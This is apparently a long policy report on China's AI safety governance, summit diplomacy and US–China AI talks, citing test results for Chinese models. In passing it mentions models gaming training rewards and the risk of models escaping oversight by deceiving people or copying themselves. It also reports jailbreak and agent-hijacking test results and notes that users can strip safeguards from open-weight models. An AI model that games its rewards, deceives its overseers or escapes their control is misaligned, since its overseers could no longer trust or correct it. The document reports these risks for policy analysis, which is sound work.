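Its most visible work so far has been bringing people together. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, according to the newsletter's *Special Edition*. A deputy mayor of Shanghai and the head of a centre under China's state planning commission also spoke, according to IT Home's *China AI Safety Commitment Framework Released* (2025). The network therefore has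 official support and gives scientists who worry about catastrophe a way to reach officials. But it may lose some of its international role to WAICO. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described WAICO as likely to become China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

Bodies with more influence over technical rules have begun working on the same risks. TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, and a state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CAICT has invited companies to register for a round of safety assessments in 2026, the newsletter ChinAI reported. Participation is voluntary, but if the Cyberspace Administration later wanted to make such tests compulsory, it would have testers and methods ready.

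### What companies have promised and published

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including by attacking them as a criminal might. According to Zhang and colleagues, the alliance added a promise in July 2025 to assess how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

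In total, 22 companies have signed at least one of the two texts. None is among the twelve developers whose frontier safety policies the research group METR compared. AI Frontiers found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024, though it described compliance outside China as patchy. CAICT said in 2025 that it would work with signatories on disclosure and testing, so Chinese officials seem to have recognised the problem.

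The most detailed Chinese framework, with its yellow and red lines, comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which have also published results from their own tests for frontier risks. The laboratory is a state-backed nonprofit, so its openness is weak evidence about companies that compete for customers. One such company, Alibaba, has published a report on how it trains, attacks and filters its models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks without publishing the results. Such tests may make DeepSeek more careful, but foreign governments can't check results they haven't seen.

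Several companies took further safety measures in the autumn of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September that Z.ai had released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. In October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department, that DeepSeek was working to stop agents from gaming the scores they receive in training, and that Moonshot AI had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi models. The staged release is probably the strongest evidence that a company takes safety seriously, because delaying part of a release gives competitors time to win users.

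American companies publish more, but their documents also have gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated safety frameworks, but that some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Outsiders need a published framework, even a vague one, to notice when a company withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, or breaks its own policy.

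### How Chinese models do in tests

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has tested a series of Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Some tests used jailbreaks, which are instructions worded to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Others checked whether an attacker could take over an AI agent by planting malicious instructions in its tasks.

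In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a jailbreak, 2025 | DeepSeek: 94% | 8% |
| Agents taken over by an attacker, 2025 | DeepSeek: 12 times as likely | Basis of comparison |
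| ExploitBench score, 2026 | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% | Well above both |
| Full control through flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, 2026 | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 tasks | Strongest models: 20 of 41 on average |

The DeepSeek figures come from GovConExec, and the Kimi figures from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The 2025 rows measure safeguards, and the 2026 rows measure ability. Chinese models did worse on both. Their weaker safeguards increase the risk, but a model that refuses very little is less dangerous if it can't carry out the hardest attacks.

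CAISI is not a neutral tester. Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and the DeepSeek test was part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. An official said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. That count is relevant to propaganda but not to whether a model would help with an attack.

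The test conditions also favoured some of the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any filters DeepSeek may add to its own service, whereas GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models that outsiders can use only through a company's service. But the American group also included gpt-oss, which is open-weight, so this difference probably does not explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

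Chinese testers, who have no reason to favor the United States, have found similar weaknesses. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's risk monitor found in early 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but those against loss of control were not. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had passed a key threshold.

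CAISI's later work looks more careful. According to NIST, it tested DeepSeek V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends, after first reproducing one of the company's own benchmark results to rule out set-up mistakes. CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. Britain's part in the Kimi K3 test is a further check on American bias, although Britain is a close ally of the United States.

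NIST calls the Kimi K3 results preliminary. The American closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores compare the models' abilities, not their safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A fair comparison of safeguards would send the same requests to the versions of both countries' models that ordinary customers use.

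Weak safeguards matter more as the models improve. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a network, though one success does not show how reliably it could do this. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, UK AISI found that the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models had shrunk in 2026. UK AISI explained that its tests measured single skills at four levels of difficulty, as well as long attacks in which the model had to plan and carry out every step itself.

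### Safeguards that users can remove

A company that sells access to a model can protect it in layers. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens what users type and what the model answers, and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. On the 2025 figures, someone who sent jailbroken requests to the American models would get an answer about once in every 12 or 13 tries:

1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5

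A company that monitors its service has a fair chance of noticing the first dozen attempts at misuse. With a downloaded model, the user runs the software, so the company's filters and account bans don't apply. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse, which the user can undo with more training. After testing GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks.

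Size is a partial obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 20 chips

Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut this to about ten. An amateur is unlikely to own that many, but a criminal group could rent them, or use a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs.

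A rule on the provider can therefore affect only what happens up to publication. A government can require the developer to test the model, leave dangerous material out of its training data, release it in stages or not publish it at all, but these requirements don't protect anyone from a copy altered after publication. In version 3.0 of its framework, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove the safeguards of open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. The framework also lists forbidden conduct for people who download these models, according to Huaqiao's transcript of the CCTV interview (2026), but Chinese authorities can do little about a user in another country.

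China's leaders have so far accepted this risk. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reported that the day after Kimi K3 came out, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned about the speed of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable danger. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and earned China goodwill, which a stricter policy would put at risk. China introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases.

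Another government could respond by barring Chinese open models from its offices and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban could protect those systems from a flawed or compromised model, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading the same model. Users could strip the safeguards from an American open model too, so a common rule on open weights would have to depend on what a model can do rather than where its developer is based.

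### Is Beijing serious?

The optimistic case relies mostly on what Chinese leaders have said. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, collected statements going back to 2017. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments. MIRI concludes that China has consistently signalled its willingness to cooperate. The seniority of the speakers supports this reading, but MIRI's proposal depends on China being willing, and a collection of promising statements leaves out any discouraging ones.

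Sceptics put more weight on China's conduct. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Another analyst told Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used earlier talks mainly to gather information and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* took a middle position, saying that safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government had not made up its mind. This view fits the domestic record best, because the official texts grow more specific every year but no regulator has yet turned their warnings about catastrophe into a duty for developers.

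A rough calculation shows why more statements will not settle the matter. Suppose an American official thinks it equally likely that Beijing is serious about catastrophic risk or that it is not. A serious government would give speeches about losing control of AI with a probability of, say, 90%, but a government that only wanted influence might do so with a probability of 70%. After hearing such a speech, the official should put the chance that Beijing is serious at:

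0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

Further speeches add little, because they express the same policy. Now suppose that a serious government has a 30% chance of blocking a dangerous open release in any one year, and the other kind has a 3% chance. If the official sees a release blocked, the estimate rises from 50% to:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.03) ≈ 91%

A year without such a decision lowers it only to about 42%, because even a serious government would usually not have acted yet. China's failure to stop Kimi K3 is therefore only weak evidence for the sceptics, especially since the model could not complete the hardest attacks.

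Several other observations would be similarly informative:

- A compulsory Chinese standard that requires tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, with a stated limit, would turn the framework's warnings into duties.
- Test results from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot that include failures would show that the 2024 commitments affect what companies do.
- If new Chinese models answered far fewer than 94% of malicious requests in a repeat of the 2025 test, their developers would have improved the safeguards whatever their government required.
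- An open release of a model that had crossed one of the Shanghai framework's red lines, with no response from regulators, would strongly support the sceptics.

The staged release of GLM-5.3 may be early evidence of whether China's domestic safeguards match its diplomacy. If Z.ai chose to stage the release itself, that shows only one developer's caution, and less careful competitors can ignore its example. But Concordia AI reported in the same September issue that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology. If the regulator asked Z.ai to hold the model back for reasons like these, it has begun to apply at home what Chinese diplomats recommend abroad.

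## What did China's presence at the AI summits change?

Chinese diplomats have used international AI summits to call for human control of AI since Britain hosted the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China has attended all four summits in the series and signed the main declaration at three of them, but none of these declarations requires China to test a model or report an accident. If inviting China has helped, the benefit must have come less directly, through what officials learned, whom they met and what Chinese institutions did afterwards.

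### The dispute over the invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China to the AI summit divided his party. His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation and wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" there, according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. Other critics likened the invitation to appeasement, according to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023).

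British officials had reasons to be suspicious of China. The government had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network. It had also joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, as Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) recounts.

Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. Chatham House added reasons closer to Britain's own interests. China already had detailed AI rules that would affect other countries, and several G7 leaders were staying away, so a Chinese delegation would make the summit more significant. Britain was unsure until the last moment whether the delegation would come, because the United States had tightened its chip export controls two weeks before the summit.

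### Two agreements at Bletchley

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented the Chinese government. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI, Alibaba and Tencent as attendees. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported that Wu told the opening session countries should test AI according to its level of risk and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". His delegation also wanted developing countries to have a larger role, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*. President Xi Jinping had made all these points two weeks earlier in his Global AI Governance Initiative, so the speech is not evidence that the summit changed China's position.

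On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Sunak called the declaration the first international statement on the nature of these risks.

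The promises to act are much weaker. In the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and accept that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. The declaration sets no deadline and provides for no inspector or penalty, so a government could change nothing without breaching it.

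The Declaration does not bind developers either. It says they have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, and encourages them to be open about their plans, but it does not require them to submit models to anyone. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* describes it as a call for developers to submit their frontier models for safety testing, which goes further than the text.

On the second day, ten countries and the EU met the heads of leading AI companies without China and reached a more practical agreement, to work together on testing new models. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share results where it was safe and to work towards common methods. This agreement was also voluntary, but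 it gave the new British and American safety institutes a role in testing.

It is unclear whether China refused to join this agreement or never had the chance. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023) reports that Wu's ministry said he had attended a ministerial meeting that day, but would not explain why China did not back the testing plan. Britain did not list him among the participants. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that "it might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries, and the testing agreement itself refers to governments with "aligned interests", so Britain probably left China out on purpose.

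In effect, Britain held a large meeting to name the risks and a smaller one to plan tests. Critics of inviting China feared its presence would compromise sensitive work, but the most sensitive work took place among allies.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

China's part in the series has changed from one summit to the next.

| Summit | Who came for China | What China signed | What the United States signed | Content on frontier AI |
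|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, researchers, Alibaba and Tencent | The Declaration but not the testing agreement | Both | Recognises possible catastrophic harm |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Officials, researchers and Tencent | None of the three government texts | All three | Plans common thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, officials and researchers | The summit statement | Nothing | Safety is one topic among several |
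| New Delhi, February 2026 | Vice Minister Chen Jiachang and a smaller delegation | The declaration | The declaration | None |

The Seoul summit, like the British one, held its leaders' session without China. Leaders of ten countries and the EU met online on 21 May 2024 and agreed to the Seoul Declaration and to a plan for their safety institutes to cooperate. That plan led to the institutes' network later that year. The declaration promised to promote "democratic values", so China was unlikely to sign it.

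Ministers met in person the next day, and Chinese officials took part. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the resulting Ministerial Statement, but China did not. Two other Bletchley signatories, Brazil and Ireland, also did not sign, but neither government is on the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) mentions that China "engaged" in the discussions but does not explain why it did not sign.

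Of the summit texts, this one came closest to a common minimum. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it escaped human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

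China probably did not object to the subject, since its own AI Safety Governance Framework listed both dangers four months later. The ministers also wanted safety institutes to share their practices and test data. China had no such institute in May 2024, which may have made the statement harder for China to sign.

The positions reversed at the Paris summit in February 2025, when China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with about 60 other governments and organisations, while the United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not adequately address national security. French officials had told CSIS months earlier that safety would be only one of the summit's five topics.

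The United States and China again endorsed the same declaration in New Delhi. It now has the support of 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency for rural development, according to India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The first count, reported in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, was 86 countries. In the declaration, participants "take note of" projects for sharing AI resources, training workers and saving energy. The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the word "frontier".

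The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that China sent a smaller delegation to New Delhi than to Paris and made fewer announcements, perhaps because the New Delhi summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Chen Jiachang spoke there mainly about development and help for poorer countries, though he also mentioned risks that countries must face together, according to I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua University's AI governance institute.

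The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). One of the summit's two priorities includes safe use. Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

### Whether companies kept their promises

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies. On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including one from China, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it assesses severe risks and when it considers them intolerable. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level (quoted in MLex, 2025).

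Four more companies joined later, including MiniMax and 01.AI from China. The British government added the new names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

METR counted 12 published frameworks among the 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six of the others had published no such framework. These were the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the American company Inflection, France's Mistral and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 12 of the 17 signatories from outside China had kept this promise, and none of the three from China had.

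Three companies are a small sample. If the eight failures had fallen on the 20 signatories at random, the chance that all three Chinese companies would be among them is:

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.05

Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. MiniMax and 01.AI also had almost no time before the deadline, but that excuse has weakened every month since. After the New Delhi summit, IAPS found that several signatories had still not published a framework, and that adherence to the promises on transparency and outside evaluation was uneven.

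The evidence here gives some support to Truss's prediction that China would not abide by anything agreed, but the prediction fits five companies from other countries equally well. It has never been properly tested at the government level, because Beijing has not promised anything at a summit that it could clearly break.

A company can also publish a safety policy as promised and later change it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 on. The Seoul commitments don't assign anyone to decide whether a new version still meets them.

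Even so, the commitments have had some effect on law. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, reports that legislators now use the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference. California has turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but China has not.

Attending a summit also had little to do with whether a company made safety commitments. Tencent attended both Bletchley and Seoul, and Alibaba attended Bletchley, but neither signed the Seoul commitments. Zhipu signed them but is not on the British list of participants for either summit. In December 2024 Alibaba did join safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. The alliance's officials may have taken the idea from Seoul, although a state-backed alliance at home would have had more influence over Alibaba than a foreign summit.

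### What China's attendance contributed

To judge the invitation, it helps to compare each result with what would probably have happened if Britain had not sent it.

The clearest gain from China's presence was scientific. Every country at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts for a report on the state of AI science, led by Yoshua Bengio. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, compared the plan to the UN's climate panel. China nominated an expert to the panel that advises the report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain could have asked for a Chinese nominee without a summit, but Chinese officials would have found it easier to ignore a report that their rivals had commissioned without them.

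The summits also brought Chinese and foreign experts together. In Paris, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, debated open-source AI with Bengio. She argued that open models make it easier to find and fix flaws, and that the secrecy of some large companies worried her more. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but accepted that openness helps people spot problems, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*. In New Delhi, a Tsinghua researcher in the Chinese delegation joined an official side event on the science of frontier safety, and a colleague of his took part in several rounds of negotiation on the summit's final documents, I-AIIG reported.

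Scientists could already meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began shortly before the Bletchley summit, but governments had fewer ways to meet. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) called AI safety one of the few opportunities for Britain and China to cooperate, and urged the foreign secretary to pursue it on a visit to Beijing. Giving diplomats a new topic to discuss is a benefit, but a small one if the discussions produce no results.

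The summits may have encouraged China to set up its own AI safety institute. Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had followed by the time of the Seoul summit. Chinese officials could see that other governments were sending institutes and that China had none. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit with "significant visibility", according to IAPS. The choice of Paris suggests that its founders wanted foreign partners to notice it.

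But the pressure on China may have come as much from being left out of the network of institutes as from being invited to the summits. The Chinese scientists behind the association also had their own reasons to want it. The summits probably affected when and how China launched the association more than whether it did.

Several other results did not depend on China's attendance. The British and American institutes would have started testing models anyway. According to METR, companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The testing agreement was among allies, and the United States and China arranged their talks on AI separately from the summits.

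China's presence at the summits has not brought the most important changes. No summit has produced a binding duty for any government, and no Chinese institute has taken part in the joint tests of the government testers' network. The thresholds that ministers hoped to propose before the Paris summit did not become a common standard, and the New Delhi declaration a year after Paris did not address the subject.

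The 27 countries that signed the plan in Seoul were free to finish it without China, so China's refusal to sign cannot have blocked the thresholds. The signatories either lost interest or could not agree among themselves.

### Does a wide table weaken safety?

People who think broad summits dilute safety can cite the change in the summit texts, from 28 countries warning of catastrophe in 2023 to 90 countries taking note of voluntary projects in 2026. CSIS found "some merit" in the complaint that the Seoul summit had already weakened the summit series by adding innovation and inclusivity to its agenda.

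A simple calculation shows why large meetings tend to produce weak texts. Suppose every participant must agree, and each independently has a 95% chance of accepting some firm duty, such as compulsory testing. The chance that all of them accept is:

- 57% for the 11 participants in the Bletchley testing agreement (0.95¹¹)
- 23% for the 29 that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (0.95²⁹)
- less than 1% for the 92 that endorsed the New Delhi declaration (0.95⁹²)

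If China were much more reluctant than the others, with only a 50% chance of accepting, adding it to the group of 11 would halve the chance of success, from 57% to 28%. Its presence in New Delhi would hardly have mattered, because the chance of success there would have been below 1% with or without it. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments influence one another, but they suggest that a reluctant China is a bigger obstacle in a small group that wants firm duties than at a summit that has already invited everyone.

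China is also not the obvious cause of the weaker language. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, which has the strongest warning in the series. The summits took on more topics because South Korea, France and India each wanted a broader agenda, and many developing countries care more about access to AI than about frontier risks. The United States opposed regulation in Paris and rejected global governance outright in New Delhi. Still, Chinese diplomats share some of the responsibility because they encouraged the turn towards development.

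The opposite view is that a weak agreement now makes a stronger one possible later. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post called the Bletchley Declaration a clear sign of progress and argued that countries cannot solve such global problems without China's support. The best precedent is probably the treaties to protect the ozone layer. In 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set no limits on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later.

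The Vienna Convention was a treaty, and the governments that signed it had already agreed to keep negotiating a protocol. Each AI summit, by contrast, has a new host and a new agenda, and nobody has the task of finishing what the last one began. Three years after Bletchley, no binding text is in preparation.

The record so far supports Sunak's decision to invite China more than it supports the hopes some people attached to it. The invitation did little harm, because allies kept the sensitive testing work to themselves, and it brought Chinese experts into a shared account of the risks. But it has not made Chinese developers safer in any way that outsiders can measure.

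This judgement could change if drafts of the declarations became available, because they would show who removed what. If an early version of the Bletchley text contained a duty to test models and Chinese negotiators removed it, inviting China weakened the declaration more than it seems. If American or British officials removed it, or if no such duty was ever there, the claim that China diluted the text would be much weaker.

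Chinese companies offer another test of whether the summit promises changed behavior. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. If the three signatories published frameworks with clear limits and the others did not, the promises probably made a difference. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 is consistent with its Seoul promise, but without a published framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the promise was the reason.

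The Geneva summit will be the next chance for governments to show that including a wide range of countries can produce concrete results. The Swiss hosts plan preparatory meetings open to governments, companies and researchers, where American and Chinese testers could agree on something small, such as a common form for reporting accidents or a joint test of one open-weight model. An agreement signed by both countries that set a specific task and a deadline would be the first at these summits. If the 2027 and 2028 summits also end in lists of voluntary projects, it will be hard to argue, five years after Bletchley, that such meetings prepare the way for firmer rules.

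## What have official US–China talks produced?

American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI directly, outside the summits. Between May 2024 and November 2026, their talks produced a statement on nuclear weapons, a plan for regular dialogue, and a plan for a direct line, called an incident channel, for warning each other of serious AI accidents. None of these is a treaty. Only American accounts exist for some of these results, so it is hard to tell how much the two governments have agreed on.

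### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Each side explained how it manages AI risks. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

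Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their own written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. They were concerned that an AI system might mistake a software fault for incoming missiles and launch a strike before anyone could correct it. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, but for China it was a new public commitment.

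The statement covers only the final decision. If an AI system selected the warnings that a president saw, and the president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still give the order but would depend on the system's selection. The statement also gives neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems, and both militaries would probably refuse such inspections.

The two governments then held no official AI dialogue until September 2026, about 22 months later.

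### A dialogue and a warning line

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. He told reporters afterwards that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" and might work together on them, according to The Next Web. They signed no agreement on AI. The leaders discussed an official dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped to put AI on a more pragmatic footing, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

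Each side then suggested that the other needed the talks more. Bessent said in June that China was willing to talk because America was ahead. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government can want to hear about a rival's accident whether it is ahead or behind, so neither explanation is needed to account for the talks.

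Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. The meeting went ahead even though, twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation. China called the accusation groundless.

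At the talks, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

Trump received Xi at the White House four days later. That morning, Trump had said he expected no moves towards AI guardrails, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi told him the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). The remark was probably also a complaint about chip controls. Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse.

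The two governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. The AI passages are only a few lines long, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
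| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| More detailed agenda | Bessent later named testing before release and human authority over important decisions | None in the public summary |

The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference could matter if the two governments later disagreed about which systems the channel covers, since an agent far weaker than what researchers call superintelligence could still shut down a hospital. It is probably harmless for now, because the White House uses the new term for AI in general.

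The gap in the agenda is more serious. Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, but China's public summary did not list this work (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Chinese officials could therefore do everything Beijing has publicly agreed to do by attending the dialogue and exchanging general views on risk.

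China still welcomed the result and called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

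### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. In May he had spoken of "standard" guardrails, and in September he had expected none. Without a definition, "minimum guardrails" could mean compulsory tests or nothing beyond the incident channel.

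Bessent gave a more specific account on CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, as AsiaOne reported. These promises differ, because a drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first but might comply with the other two if a general had ordered the battle.

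Chinese officials have not confirmed any of the three versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The article contains nothing about military decisions or minimum guardrails. It uses "super intelligence" once, when reporting something Trump said, and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks.

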